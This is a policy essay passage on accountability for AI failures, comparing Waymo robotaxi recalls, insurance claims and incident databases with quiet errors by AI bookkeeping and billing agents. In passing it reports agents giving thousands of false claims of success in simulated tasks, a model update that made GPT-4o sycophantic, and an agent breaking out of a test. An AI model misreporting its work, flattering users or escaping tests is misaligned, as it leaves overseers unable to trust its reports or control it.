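A recall requires a defect, and there is no common standard for what counts as one in an agent. In Waymo's school bus recall, traffic law supplied the standard. Suppose an agent enters 2% of invoices incorrectly. If the test were a significant number of failures in normal use, as the court held for truck wheels, that agent would be defective, and so might every other agent on the market. If the test were whether the agent does worse than a human clerk, an agent with a serious and easily fixed fault could pass. Waymo's Safety Board reviewed how often human drivers pass school buses illegally and still decided on a recall. A workable standard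 for agents would probably also have to consider whether the particular fault is repeatable and whether customers would have expected it.

A recall also requires a list of affected users. Waymo could compile its list easily because it builds the driving system, owns the cars and runs the service. An agent may combine several companies' products, and the company that finds the fault may not know who is using the agent. Some business customers also stay on a dated version of a model so that its behaviour doesn't change, and they won't get a fix until they switch. Waymo's recalls are a poor template in this respect because they skip the step agents would need most, which is finding the owners and telling them.

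The developer of an open-weight model can't repair the copies users have downloaded or the models they have built from them. It can only publish a corrected version and ask hosting sites to take down the old one. Many car owners ignore recall letters too, but vehicle registration at least gives the manufacturer an address to write to, and there is no such registration for downloaded models.

### Three weeks of faulty entries

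Even when a developer can update every copy, an agent's past work stays as it was. An invented example shows how much this matters.

A software company sells a bookkeeping agent to 300 firms. On Monday 2 March it releases an update with a fault. When a supplier sends a credit note, which lowers what the firm owes, the agent enters it as a bill, which raises it. On Friday 20 March a customer notices, and over the weekend the company restores the old version. Each firm handles 60 documents a working day, and 2% of them are credit notes:

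300 firms × 15 days × 60 documents × 0.02 = 5,400 wrong entries

If the average credit note is for $200, each mistake overstates what a firm owes by $400, because the agent added $200 instead of subtracting it. The overstatements total $2.16 million, or $7,200 per firm.

On Monday 23 March all 300 firms have a working agent, so the recall is 100% complete by the measure NHTSA uses for cars, even though all 5,400 entries are still wrong.

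| Step | Waymo's school-bus recall | The bookkeeping agent |
|---|---|---|
| State the fault | Cars that have stopped for a school bus drive on too early | From 2 to 20 March, the agent entered credit notes as bills |
| List what it affected | 3,067 cars | 300 firms and 5,400 entries |
| Remedy it | Update the software | Update the software, correct the entries, recover overpayments and amend any reports based on them |
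| Measure completion | Share of cars with new software | Share of entries corrected |
| Test the repair | Look for later passings | Check a sample of new entries, and of the corrected ones |

The agent's past errors still need correcting after the agent is fixed, unlike those of a car that passed a school bus in October without hitting anyone. A better comparison is a medical laboratory that discovers a faulty instrument. Repairing the instrument protects future patients, but the laboratory also has to repeat the old tests and call the doctors who have already used the results.

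The difficulty of the clean-up depends mostly on the records. If the agent's logs show each document's type and which version handled it, a search will produce the 5,400 entries in minutes. If those logs are on the customers' systems, the software company has to send search instructions to all 300 firms, and some won't follow them. If only 200 firms do, 1,800 wrong entries will remain.

Without such logs, someone might have an agent reread all 270,000 documents. But if the agent wrongly "corrected" one in a thousand of the 264,600 correct entries, it would create about 265 new errors in places where nobody had reason to expect any.

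The software company's contracts might require it to tell its customers, but the AI laws in force probably don't. The EU's AI Act will require providers of high-risk systems to correct, withdraw or recall a system that breaks the Act's rules and to inform the companies using it. However, this duty is part of the high-risk rules, which have been postponed, and ordinary bookkeeping is unlikely to count as high-risk.

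### Powers to take a model off the market

The European Commission has the broadest power of this kind. Under Article 93 of the AI Act, it can request that the provider of a general-purpose model restrict the model's availability, withdraw it from the market or recall it. If the provider doesn't comply, the Commission can fine it up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can also demand access to the model to evaluate it, and can accept binding commitments from the provider instead of requesting these measures.

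These enforcement powers took effect on 2 August 2026. By early December the Commission had not publicly used Article 93 to restrict, withdraw or recall any model.

The Act defines the recall of an AI system as getting it returned to the provider, taking it out of service or disabling its use. It has no separate definition for a model, so it isn't entirely clear what recalling one would involve. A hosted model is simple enough to disable. If the weights have been published, the Commission could order the developer to stop distributing them, but existing copies would go on working. Nothing in the definition covers correcting what a model has already produced. The recall power seems designed for models that break the rules or pose large-scale risks, and the Commission would be unlikely to use it over 5,400 bookkeeping entries.

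National authorities in the EU can order the correction, withdrawal or recall of an AI system, as distinct from the model inside it, if the system endangers health, safety or fundamental rights. In the United States, neither California's SB 53 nor New York's RAISE Act gives officials a recall power like NHTSA's.

Regulators have used older laws to take AI products away from users. Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data in March 2023, and ChatGPT was unavailable in the country for about four weeks. In 2021 the US Federal Trade Commission made Everalbum, a photo app company, delete facial recognition models built from users' pictures without proper consent. Both cases were mainly about how companies obtained and used personal data. An agent that used only lawful data but made calculation errors would give these regulators far fewer grounds to act.

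### Does continuous updating make recalls unnecessary?

Some people in the car industry think software has made recalls obsolete. Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, complained in 2023 that calling an over-the-air update a recall was "anachronistic and just flat wrong". The argument is stronger for hosted AI models. Developers change them often and can withdraw a bad version in a day, so a formal process would add paperwork to repairs that happen anyway. It might also delay them if a company's lawyers wanted to check whether each fix amounted to admitting a defect.

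Waymo's record gives some support to this view. The company fixed the school-bus software before it decided on a recall, and the recall didn't prevent the later incidents. But without a recall filing, Waymo would not have had to publicly disclose the cause of the fault or the date of the fix, and NHTSA would have had no remedy to test. Updates can also introduce faults. By Waymo's account, an update caused the school-bus fault, and an update to GPT-4o made it sycophantic. Customers have a greater need to know which version of the software did their work when a company changes it often.

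Proposals for correcting AI models after release have mostly focused on severe dangers. In 2023 Joe O'Brien, Shaun Ee and Zoe Williams, researchers at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, proposed that developers prepare a range of "deployment corrections", from restricting particular users or features to shutting a model down. They recommended that developers keep control over access to their models, which is a reason not to release the weights, and agree in advance with business customers that such interruptions may happen. These measures would help with a dangerous model but would do little for the firms with wrong credit notes, which need a list of the affected entries rather than a shutdown.

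A formal recall for every model update would be excessive, because most updates change thousands of small behaviours and the developer often couldn't say which were faults. The duty could be limited to cases where a company finds a specific fault that has probably left errors in its customers' records. The company would then have to tell those customers what went wrong, between which dates, and how to find the affected work. It would also have to send a regulator the same notice, with a count of the errors customers had corrected.

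This would embarrass the bookkeeping company and might lose it some customers, so without a duty to do it, the company has a reason to restore the old version over the weekend and keep quiet. One firm has complained and will get its 18 entries corrected. The other 299 firms would notice no difference in the agent between Friday and Monday, and would have no reason to check what it did in March.

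## Insurance claims as a record of harm

A company may prefer to keep quiet about a fault in its product, but people who lose money because of the fault have a reason to report it. When a robotaxi dents a parked van, the van's owner can claim the repair cost from the operator's liability insurance, which pays for harm the operator is legally responsible for. Because the insurer will have to pay, it inspects the damage, looks for signs of fraud and works out who was at fault. This happens whether or not the operator decides to report the crash. Insurers also record the dates of each loss and claim, so their files show how long harm takes to be reported.

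The insurer's check is less independent when the operator holds the best evidence. Carrier Management (2026) describes crashes in which the vehicle's data settled within minutes whether the driver or the automation was to blame, when testimony could not. Manufacturers hold that data. Insurance Times reports that insurers in Britain may get access to it after an incident but have no guaranteed right to do so. NAMIC (2026), a trade association of American insurers, expects automated-vehicle crashes to involve several policies at once and raise difficult liability questions.

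### The Swiss Re study

Waymo and Swiss Re, a company that insures other insurers, have used liability claims to compare robotaxis with human drivers. Waymo's *New Swiss Re study* (2024) covers claims from 25.3 million driverless miles in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin. The researchers estimated how many claims human drivers would have produced over the same distance, using Swiss Re's records of more than 500,000 claims over more than 200 billion miles. For a second comparison, they used only human-driven cars from 2018 to 2021 with safety aids such as automatic emergency braking.

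| Type of claim | Waymo | Expected for human drivers | Reduction | Reduction against newer cars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Property damage | 9 | 78 | 88% | 86% |
| Bodily injury | 2 | 26 | 92% | 90% |

The differences are large, but they are based on only 11 claims. If we treat the human figures as exact and the claims as independent, the 95% range for the reduction is 78% to 95% for property damage and 72% to 99% for injuries. Even the low ends would be a big improvement on human drivers.

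Timing is a bigger concern for the injury figure. Both injury claims were still open when Waymo announced the results, and people can file injury claims long after a crash. If people had later filed three more claims for the same miles, the reduction would have been 81% instead of 92%. The human baseline is also uncertain because insurers usually have to estimate how far their customers drive.

The result also applies only to Waymo. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024) compared early crash rates in San Francisco and found about 14 crashes per million miles for Waymo's driverless cars and about 60 for Cruise's.

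Waymo has driven more than ten times as far since the study, but neither company appears to have published a larger comparison of claims, and nobody seems to have repeated the study independently. The nearest independent check is the IIHS comparison of crashes, which found 68% fewer for Waymo. *Wyamos Are Way Safer Than Human Drivers, IIHS Finds* (Jergler, 2026) reports that this comparison is based on 64 driverless crashes in 50 million miles. *IIHS Says Waymo Data Point to Lower Crash Rates in Limited Deployments* (Washington, 2026) reports that, in NAMIC's view, insurers still need credible data on how often automated cars cause losses, why, and what repairs cost before they can price automated miles differently from human ones.

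Verisk's *ClaimSearch Trends Report* gives a rough public count, based on searching a large industry database for words that suggest a self-driving car. It found about 100 claims in 2021 and more than 400 in 2025. Without mileage data, we can infer little about safety from this increase.

### What liability claims leave out

Most robotaxi crashes never become liability claims. Jang (2026), in *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift*, puts Waymo's rate of federally reported crashes at about 5.4 per million miles. The rate of liability claims in the Swiss Re study was about 0.43 per million miles, less than a tenth of that. The two rates come from different periods, but most of the gap probably reflects what each record includes. Crash reports include collisions that were someone else's fault and collisions that caused only scratches.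 Waymo estimates that in 41% of its reported collisions with vehicles or objects, no vehicle's speed changed by 1 mph or more. Many owners would not file a claim for such minor damage.

Unclaimed small losses don't necessarily bias the comparison in Waymo's favour, because people also leave small losses unclaimed after crashes with human drivers. Two neighbours might settle a scraped bumper in cash to keep their premiums down. Someone whose car was scraped by a robotaxi has no such reason to spare a large company a claim, so people may even claim for a larger share of small losses after crashes with Waymo's cars.

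The amount insurers pay is a worse guide to safety than the number of claims. Insurers can pay more for a survivor who needs lifelong care than for a death, and they pay nothing for a near miss. Payouts also depend on repair prices. In *Robotaxi incidents put autonomous vehicle risk models under pressure*, Garlick quotes the lawyer Ben Gardner, who expects automated cars to have fewer but more expensive accidents because their sensors and cameras cost so much to replace. Total payouts could therefore stay level while injuries fell.

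### Should only at-fault crashes count?

The most disputed omission is crashes in which the robotaxi was not at fault. Some robotaxi supporters think these should be left out. A car that another driver hits at a red light did not cause the crash, and a robotaxi's sensors often record enough to establish who did. Insurers also assess fault for human drivers, so claims can readily be used to compare them with robotaxis.

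In *Blame-Free Robotaxi Crashes Are Still Crashes*, Koopman argues that fault alone is a misleading test. Koopman imagines a robotaxi that brakes harder than people do, so drivers behind keep running into it and usually get the blame. The robotaxi could crash twice as often as a human driver without ever being at fault, and none of those crashes would count against it in a study of liability claims.

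Fault is often shared, too. Koopman describes a crash in which a robotaxi turned left in front of an oncoming car that was speeding, and one person in each vehicle was hurt. The operator mostly blamed the other driver. That may have been legally correct, but turning left was still a mistake, and waiting would have avoided the crash. A record of blame doesn't measure this kind of defensive driving.

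Koopman also distrusts how blame gets decided. The company has most of the data and a strong interest in the outcome. After two of its robotaxis hit the same towed vehicle on the same trip, one operator blamed the "improperly" positioned vehicle, then recalled its software to fix the fault. A pedestrian with no insurer and a modest injury may not find a lawyer willing to take on a large company. A court case can last years, and if the company settles, the court may never decide who was at fault.

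The best reply is to count every crash, whoever was at fault, and see whether the advantage disappears. Waymo does this for its own cars using the crash reports it files with NHTSA. Over 271.3 million driverless miles to June 2026, it counted 82% fewer injury crashes than its benchmark for human drivers. The benchmark includes an allowance for injury crashes never reported to the police. Without that allowance, the reduction would be about 74%, still far from the doubled crash rate of Koopman's imagined car.

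The breakdown by crash type gives Koopman's worry some support, however. Waymo had 96% fewer injury crashes between vehicles at intersections than expected, but only 48% fewer rear-end injury crashes (88 instead of 169). A study of liability claims would miss much of that difference. The 88 include crashes where the robotaxi was the vehicle behind, so they don't show that hard braking was the cause.

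Deaths are harder to compare because there have been so few. Koopman divides each death equally among the vehicles in the crash. At roughly 100 million miles, Waymo's cars had been in one fatal crash with three vehicles and one with seven:

1/3 + 1/7 ≈ 0.48 deaths

Koopman compares this with 0.63, the chance that an average human driver would have at least one fatal crash over that distance, and calls the two roughly comparable. But 0.48 is a number of deaths, not a probability. A better comparison, from a reader's reply, is the American average of 1.26 deaths per 100 million miles. On that basis, Waymo's rate was well under half the human rate, though two crashes are far too few to be confident about it.

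Koopman proposes publishing both all crashes per mile and at-fault crashes per mile. If the at-fault rate fell while the total rate stayed the same, robotaxis would merely have shifted the blame to other people. This proposal seems right, and it requires little extra work because operators already have to report the crashes.

### Estimating claims that have not arrived

Insurers can't wait years to find out what last year's accidents will cost, so they estimate the claims that are "incurred but not reported": the loss has happened but nobody has claimed for it yet. A standard technique is the chain-ladder method. The insurer groups claims by the year of the loss and counts how many it knew about at the end of each later year. The resulting table is called a triangle, because recent years have fewer entries:

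| Year of loss | Known after one year | Known after two years |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 100 | 150 |
| 2025 | 200 | Not yet known |

The claims for 2024 grew by a factor of 150/100, or 1.5, in their second year. If those for 2025 grow in the same way, the total will be

200 × 1.5 = 300

so about 100 claims are still to come.

If the insurer has data from more past years, it combines them. If 2023 had gone from 80 claims to 112, the factor would be (112 + 150) / (80 + 100), or about 1.46, and the estimate for 2025 would be 291. Claims may also keep arriving in a third year. The insurer then multiplies by another factor, and this chain of factors gives the method its name. If claims typically grow by another 10% in the third year, the estimate becomes 200 × 1.5 × 1.1 = 330.

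The method works only if claims keep arriving at the same pace, and the pace depends on the kind of harm. Verisk found that people filed more than 95% of the fire claims from California's November 2018 Camp Fire before the end of that year, but filed about 35% of the smoke claims in 2020 or later. Both kinds of damage came from the same fire, but the owner of a burnt house knows about the loss at once.

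The pace of claims can also differ between events. Smoke accounted for 3% of the claims in the first month after the Camp Fire and 30% after the Los Angeles fires of January 2025. Verisk warns that many more smoke claims may follow if the Camp Fire pattern repeats. But if people in Los Angeles claimed sooner, an insurer that applied the Camp Fire growth factor to their claims would expect far too many claims.

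The method is also harder to apply to robotaxis. Jang points out that every software release can change the risk, whereas a population of human drivers changes slowly. Claims may also arrive faster because the cars have sensors, and Jang calls for a new way of estimating late claims that accounts for this. If 90% of the 2025 claims in the example had already arrived, the true total would be 222, and the estimate of 300 would be much too high.

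When an insurer has too little experience of one place, it can borrow from others. Under what actuaries call credibility theory, the estimate is a weighted average of the local rate and the overall rate, with more weight on the local rate as local mileage grows. Between June 2025 and April 2026, Waymo reported 74 crashes in Austin in about 7.3 million miles, or 10.15 per million. The rate across the four cities Jang studied was 5.59. Jang calculates that Austin's own record deserves a weight of only 0.115:

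0.115 × 10.15 + 0.885 × 5.59 ≈ 6.1 crashes per million miles

Even Phoenix, with about 47 million miles, gets a weight of less than half.

Insurers of AI agents have much less data. Most agent products are too new to have several years of past claims, and developers often replace the underlying model within months, so last year's claims may come from a system nobody uses any more. There are probably very few claims as well. If two claims become three, the factor is also 1.5, but one more or one fewer late claim would change it to 2 or 1. Even with years of stable data, insurers would miss the errors nobody ever finds, because those never produce a claim.

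Exposure is also harder to measure for agents than for robotaxis. PYMNTS's *Insurers Price Robots by the Day, Robotaxis by the Mile* (2026) reports that insurers price robotaxi cover by the mile. An agent's natural unit is the task, but one task may be renaming a file and the next paying a $400,000 invoice.

### What insurance covers agents

Until recently, most business policies neither mentioned AI nor excluded it. Insurers call this "silent" cover. According to the law firm Fenwick, a cyber policy might pay for a data breach involving an AI system, and technology errors and omissions (E&O) insurance might pay when faulty software costs a client money. Jones Day (2026), another law firm, says cyber or property insurance might cover a business whose supply chain stops because an AI logistics system fails.

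Insurers are now adding exclusions. The most influential come from the Insurance Services Office (ISO), which is part of Verisk and writes standard wording that many American insurers use. Its three optional forms took effect in January 2026. Big I's *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures* gives their definition of generative AI, which covers any system trained on data that can create content or responses, including text and code. An agent that runs on a language model would almost certainly qualify. Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026) describes these forms and a broader exclusion from the insurer Berkley:

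| Exclusion | Insurance it applies to | AI-related losses it removes |
|---|---|---|
| ISO form CG 40 47 | General liability | Bodily injury, property damage, and "personal and advertising injury", such as libel |
| ISO form CG 40 48 | General liability | Personal and advertising injury only |
| ISO form CG 35 08 | Liability for products and completed work | Bodily injury and property damage |
| Berkley's "absolute" exclusion | Directors and officers, E&O, and fiduciary liability | Losses from almost any use or development of AI, including failure to spot AI content from others |

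The ISO forms would change little for most of the agent errors described so far. General liability insurance mainly covers injuries and damage to physical things, and usually would not have paid for a wrong ledger entry anyway. Berkley's exclusion matters more, because a bookkeeping software company would normally turn to its E&O insurance if a customer sued over faulty entries.

It is unclear how many policies contain these exclusions. *Chubb Is Excluding the Risk Its Own CEO Says AI Will Solve* (The Intelligence Council, 2026) reports that at least six major insurers had filed their own AI exclusions with state regulators by April. Filing lets an insurer use an exclusion but doesn't show how often it does. In July, neither a lawyer who handles such disputes nor someone who helped write the ISO forms could tell Insurance Journal how widely insurers had adopted them, and no leading court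 case had yet settled how to interpret them. Some insurers may prefer to charge extra for AI risks, since a policy that excludes AI is less attractive to a business that uses it everywhere.

A small specialist market has developed alongside the exclusions. The Intelligence Council reports that two agencies at Lloyd's of London, the insurance market, sell cover for risks that the larger insurers have dropped. Since 2018, the German reinsurer Munich Re has insured AI providers' promises about how well their systems will perform. In 2025, the Canadian company Armilla began offering cover through Lloyd's for legal claims that arise when an AI tool performs worse than expected.

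Cover of this kind depends on a measured standard. Suppose an insurer tests an agent, finds that it handles 95% of invoices correctly, and agrees to pay if errors rise well above 5%. If accuracy fell to 85%, the insurer could have to pay, but only if somebody measured the drop. It would not pay for the 5% of invoices that the agent got wrong from the start, because those errors were part of the expected performance.

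No one seems to have published a count of insurance claims for agents' mistakes, not even a rough one like Verisk's for self-driving cars. Lawsuits are public, and a study by the insurance broker Gallagher, cited in Insurance Journal, found that AI-related suits rose by 137% between 2024 and 2025. But these suits have mostly concerned intellectual property, privacy, discrimination and what companies told their investors, and a mistake such as a wrong figure in a supplier ledger rarely reaches court.

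Exclusions could make claims an even worse record of harm. If an insurer stopped covering AI losses in January, its AI claims would fall during the year even if agents caused just as much harm. Policyholders would have a reason not to mention an agent when they described a loss, while the insurer would have a reason to look for an agent's involvement, because finding it could mean not having to pay. Insurers might then investigate some disputed claims more thoroughly than they do now, although the results would mostly stay in private files.

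### When an agent's mistake leads to a claim

A claim needs somebody who knows of a loss, a cause they can establish, and a policy that covers it. A robotaxi's dent in a parked van usually meets all three conditions. Agents' mistakes often fail at least one:

| Mistake | Does anyone know of a loss? | Can they trace it to the agent? | Might a policy cover it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| An agent corrupts a record | Often late or never | Only if the logs survive | Probably not |
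| An agent underpays a supplier | Yes, the supplier | Seldom | No claim needed |
| An agent pays a fraudster | Yes, once the real supplier complains | Usually, from the company's own logs | Perhaps crime insurance |
| An agent writes a security flaw | Not until an attacker uses it | Only through the code's history | Perhaps cyber insurance |

The wholesaler's olive oil figure is a corrupted record. If the wholesaler sold 20,000 cases at a loss of 10 cents each, it lost $2,000, and the remaining $64,000 gap in the budget was not an actual loss of money. The $2,000 may be less than the deductible, the part of a loss the policyholder pays. It is also unclear which insurance would apply. Cyber policies often pay to restore damaged data, but typically after an attack or a system failure, and few insurers would compensate a company for setting a bad price.

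The victim of a wrong payment usually knows about it. But if a supplier is underpaid and the customer then pays the difference, nobody has a loss that an insurer would cover, so the most noticeable of these mistakes doesn't appear in claims data. A claim is more likely if the money went to a fraudster and the company can't recover it. Even then, the insurer may record it as payment fraud, and a search of the claims for agents' mistakes would miss it.

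None of the customers the billing agent overcharged would file a claim for $3.60. A class action, a single lawsuit on behalf of all of them, could recover the full $180,000 and might lead the company to claim on its E&O insurance. But a customer or lawyer would first have to notice the extra 30 cents a month.

A dormant security flaw leads to no insurance claim until someone exploits it, and then the claim may be large. If a hacker used one to break into a hospital's computer systems, the insurer would probably pay specialists to find out how. They might find the flaw without asking whether a person or an AI agent wrote the code, since the answer would not usually affect the payout.

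The answer would matter if the policy had an AI exclusion, and the hospital could lose its cover because of the delay. Cyber policies usually apply to breaches that the policyholder discovers while the policy is in force, no matter when the underlying mistake occurred. Suppose an agent writes the flaw in March, the hospital renews its policy in July with a new exclusion for AI, and a thief uses the flaw in November. The hospital had silent cover for the agent's mistakes in March, but the break-in falls under the July policy, which excludes those mistakes.

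## How public attention shapes oversight of crashes and quiet failures

An insurer investigates a loss because it may have to pay for it, but regulators, journalists and voters have to choose which failures to pursue from among those they hear about. Psychologists and risk researchers have studied why some failures get far more attention than others that do as much damage.

### Availability, signal value and amplification

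People often judge how common something is by how easily they can think of examples. In *Availability* (1973), the psychologists Tversky and Kahneman called this the availability heuristic. It usually works because common things are generally easier to remember, but it misleads people when something other than frequency makes examples easy to recall.

Tversky and Kahneman asked 152 people whether each of five letters, including K, appears more often as the first or the third letter of English words. All five are more common in third place, but 105 people chose first place for most of the letters, and the median estimate was that first place was twice as common. Words that begin with K are easier to think of than words with K in third place, such as "ask".

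People may judge the risk of AI failures by how easily they can recall examples. A robotaxi crash is easy to recall because it comes with a video, a street and an injured person, but people may not know of any case of an agent entering a wrong figure, however often it happens. Tversky and Kahneman suggested that people also judge the chance of a one-off event by how easily they can imagine a story that leads to it. A car hitting a child is easy to picture, while it takes several steps to imagine a misnamed filter in March causing a wholesaler to sell olive oil at a loss in April. They offered this idea about stories as speculation, though, and their experiments tested simpler judgements, such as those about letters and word lists.

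Some accidents draw attention for a better reason, which is what people learn from them about harm still to come. *The Social Amplification of Risk* (Kasperson, Renn and colleagues, 1988) calls this an accident's "signal value", an idea from earlier research by co-author Paul Slovic. A train wreck that kills many people may cause little alarm because people think they understand trains, while a small nuclear reactor accident can cause great alarm if people take it to mean that nobody fully understands or controls the technology. The radiation released in the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania will probably kill no one, but the accident led to stricter regulation, reduced operation of reactors worldwide and stronger opposition to nuclear power.

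If signal value drives attention, a minor robotaxi crash should worry people more than a worse crash by a human driver, at least until robotaxis become familiar. An agent breaking out of a test should worry them a lot, since it suggests the developer isn't in control. A missing refund should hardly worry them, because people are used to billing mistakes.

Kasperson and colleagues built these ideas into a wider framework, the social amplification of risk. Scientists, officials, journalists, campaigners and friends each pass on only some of the news about an event and add their own emphasis. Concern tends to grow when there is a lot of information, when experts disagree, or when the story is dramatic or calls up powerful images. People then act on their concern, and their actions have further effects. After Switzerland recalled 200 tons of contaminated Vacherin Mont d'Or cheese, worldwide consumption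 of the cheese fell by more than 25%, which hurt rival French producers.

The same process can weaken concern. The paper's examples from the 1980s include smoking, driving without a seat belt and indoor radon, a radioactive gas. Quiet agent errors are also likely to cause little concern, because journalists have no pictures to show and experts have little to argue about in public. The framework explains reactions better than it forecasts them, and Kasperson and colleagues left open whether it could ever predict which risks would provoke a strong response.

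### How safe people want automated cars to be

Shariff, Bonnefon and Rahwan (2021), in *How safe is safe enough?*, surveyed a representative sample of Americans and analysed 1,745 responses. Half the participants said how much safer than the average driver a self-driving car would have to be before they would ride in it. The other half answered the same question about a human driver for Uber or Lyft. Only 11% would ride in a self-driving car that was 10% safer than average.

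Much of this comes from how people rate their own driving rather than from anything about machines. The median participant believed that 66% of accidents would disappear if everyone drove as they did, so a car slightly better than average seemed less safe than their own driving. The question didn't let people rate themselves as worse than average, but a second survey without that limit also found inflated self-ratings. People were clearly stricter with self-driving cars than with human drivers only when the car or driver would avoid 75% or 90% of accidents.

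In *Self-Driving Vehicles against Human Drivers*, Liu, Wang and Vincent used a less direct method with about 1,050 people in South Korea and China. One group said whether they would accept various risks from human-driven cars, such as one death a year per 10,000 people, and another group did the same for self-driving cars. The researchers compared the risk that equal shares of each group accepted. For example, half of the Koreans asked about human-driven cars accepted about one death a year per 100,000 people, while half of those asked about self-driving cars accepted only about one per 455,000.

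Averaged over several such shares, the results say how many times safer a self-driving car would have to be. These can be converted into percentages, since a car that is four times as safe has 75% fewer crashes:

| Type of harm | South Korea | China |
|---|---|---|
| Property damage | 3.5 times as safe (71% fewer) | 3.5 times (71% fewer) |
| Injury | 4.0 times (75% fewer) | 2.4 times (58% fewer) |
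| Death | 5.5 times (82% fewer) | 4.7 times (79% fewer) |

Waymo may already meet the standard for injuries, since IIHS found that it had 81% fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers. So far, there have been too few deaths to tell whether it meets the standard for deaths. The comparison is rough because Americans may want something different from Koreans, and because people say in surveys that they would accept less risk than they actually live with. South Korea's actual road death rate was more than eight times the rate that half of the Koreans surveyed would accept from human drivers.

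In a follow-up by Liu and colleagues, 292 Chinese students imagined a taxi ride with either a human driver or a self-driving car, both with average safety. They accepted less risk from the self-driving car, and lower trust explained the difference better than fear did. If trust matters more than fear, a company that conceals a crash, as Cruise did, may lose more public acceptance than it would from the crash alone.

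*Community Driving-Safety Deterioration as a Push Factor for Public Endorsement* (2026) points out that most studies measure how risky people find automated cars, but few measure how risky they find the human drivers around them. In one study the paper cites, pedestrians and cyclists viewed automated cars more favourably than regular drivers did.

People may also judge the same mistake more harshly when a machine makes it. In *Blaming automated vehicles in difficult situations*, 198 people each read six stories about driving mistakes that led to crashes, and those who read about automated cars assigned more blame than those who read about human drivers. *Humans, machines, and double standards?* found a similar gap for dilemmas in which the car must sacrifice either its passenger or pedestrians, and the gap narrowed when the researchers gave the car human characteristics. But *Low-rank human-like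 agents are trusted more and blamed less in human-autonomy teaming* cites two studies with conflicting results. In one, people held an automated car less responsible than a human driver for an equally severe crash, while in the other they blamed the automation more. The evidence that people want automated cars to be safer is stronger than the evidence that they blame these cars more.

### The child in Santa Monica

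On the morning of 23 January 2026, a Waymo car hit a child near Grant Elementary School in Santa Monica, California, during school drop-off. Waymo wrote that the child suddenly came out from behind a double-parked SUV and that the car braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before contact, according to Santa Monica Next's *Waymo Robotaxi Strikes Child Near Santa Monica Elementary School* (2026). Because kinetic energy is proportional to the square of speed, this braking removed at least seven-eighths of the car's kinetic energy.

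Police said the child entered the road outside the crosswalk and away from the crossing guard. Axios' *Feds investigating after Waymo robotaxi hits a child near a school* (2026) reports that first responders examined the child and did not report any injuries, but Waymo later told NHTSA the child had minor ones.

Waymo was also prompt. NHTSA (2026) records that the company reported the crash on the day it happened and filed its SGO report on 28 January, the last day of the five-day limit. Waymo also published a blog post on 28 January, and NHTSA announced an investigation the next day. By comparison, Services Australia waited 83 days for OpenAI's email about the Medicare break-in.

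The federal investigation of a Waymo robotaxi that struck a child near a California elementary school was the second recent investigation into how Waymo's cars behave near children, according to Insurance Journal's *Waymo Probed After Robotaxi Struck Child Near California School* (2026). The crash was only the second in federal records in which a Waymo car made contact with a child, according to KQED's *Waymo Under Federal Investigation After Robotaxi Strikes Child Outside Elementary School*.

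NHTSA's summary listed one crash and one injury. A federal investigation would have been very unlikely if a human driver had given a child a minor injury. The extra scrutiny is partly reasonable, because thousands of cars run the same software and any fault in it can repeat. *Child struck by Waymo near elementary school in Santa Monica* (Cota-Robles, 2026) reports Waymo's claim that the car slowed faster than a human driver could have. Even if that is true, it doesn't settle whether 17 mph was too fast for passing double-parked cars outside a school. If it was, Waymo's cars may be making the same mistake near other schools every morning, usually without hitting anyone.

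Attention can also make robotaxis look worse than they are. Tech Brew's *The robotaxi trust problem* mentions the Santa Monica crash alongside Electrek's estimate that Tesla's robotaxis crash once every 57,000 miles, nearly four times as often as human drivers. That estimate is based on 14 crashes in roughly 800,000 miles. The five most recent included a Tesla backing into a pole or tree at 1 mph and a collision with a bus while the Tesla was stationary. Human drivers often don't report crashes that minor, so the true difference may be smaller.

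### What reaches an incident database

Several public databases collect AI incidents so that researchers and policymakers can learn from them. Most depend heavily on news reports. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) describes the route into a database as a funnel. Someone has to detect the harm, recognise it as an AI failure and disclose it, and then the people running the database have to pick up the report and decide that it fits. The paper places fatal automated-vehicle crashes investigated by a regulator among the events most likely to reach a database.

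The losses multiply. With made-up but plausible chances for each step, the difference is enormous:

| Step | Fatal robotaxi crash | Wrong figure in a ledger |
|---|---|---|
| Someone detects the harm | 100% | 30% |
| Someone recognises it as an AI failure | 95% | 50% |
| Someone makes it public | 100% | 1% |
| The database picks it up | 90% | 50% |
| It fits the database's definition | 100% | 80% |
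| Chance of inclusion | 86% | 0.06% |

On these numbers, the database would include six in every seven fatal crashes but only about one in 1,700 wrong figures.

Definitions can exclude quiet errors. According to Sidhu and colleagues, the AIAAIC Repository defines an incident as a sudden event that "becomes public", so an error that nobody outside the company hears about doesn't count, however much harm it causes. The AI Incident Database has a broader definition that includes near harm. Anyone can submit a report, and a leaderboard encourages submissions. But *From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) found that contributors submit only a very small fraction of the incidents that appear in the media, almost all of them from reports in English.

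News editors also choose stories for reasons other than the amount of harm done. *Scheming in the wild* (2026) argues that they favour stories that are new, emotional or about a particular person, and are likely to pass over technical failures in which nobody dies. Coverage of disasters depends partly on where they happen. *Identifying and Investigating Global News Coverage of Critical Events* (2025) cites a finding that a disaster in Africa needs 40 times as many deaths as one in Eastern Europe to get the same coverage in American media.

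The available figures allow only a partial comparison between cars and agents. *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* (2025) found that Tesla was the company using the AI system in 39 entries in the AI Incident Database, or 6%, slightly more than Facebook's 36. Those entries predate Tesla's robotaxi service, so they concern its other cars and products. No database seems to publish a count of quiet agent errors. For a sense of scale, *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) analysed 1,901 recorded AI incidents of all kinds, while Advani found 2,041 false claims of success in two sets of simulated tasks. The simulated failures harmed nobody, so they don't belong in an incident database. But if real agents fail even a fraction as often, their errors must far outnumber the recorded incidents.

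*Whose Risks Count?* links OpenAI to more incidents than any company registered with the US Securities and Exchange Commission except Alphabet. This may reflect how many people use ChatGPT, how closely journalists watch OpenAI, or both.

Public attention also distorts trends in reported AI incidents. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) explains that growing interest in AI brings in more reports, while individual failures get less coverage as AI becomes routine. The two effects partly cancel out, but underreporting is probably much stronger, according to the paper. The number of recorded incidents could therefore level off because journalists have lost interest.

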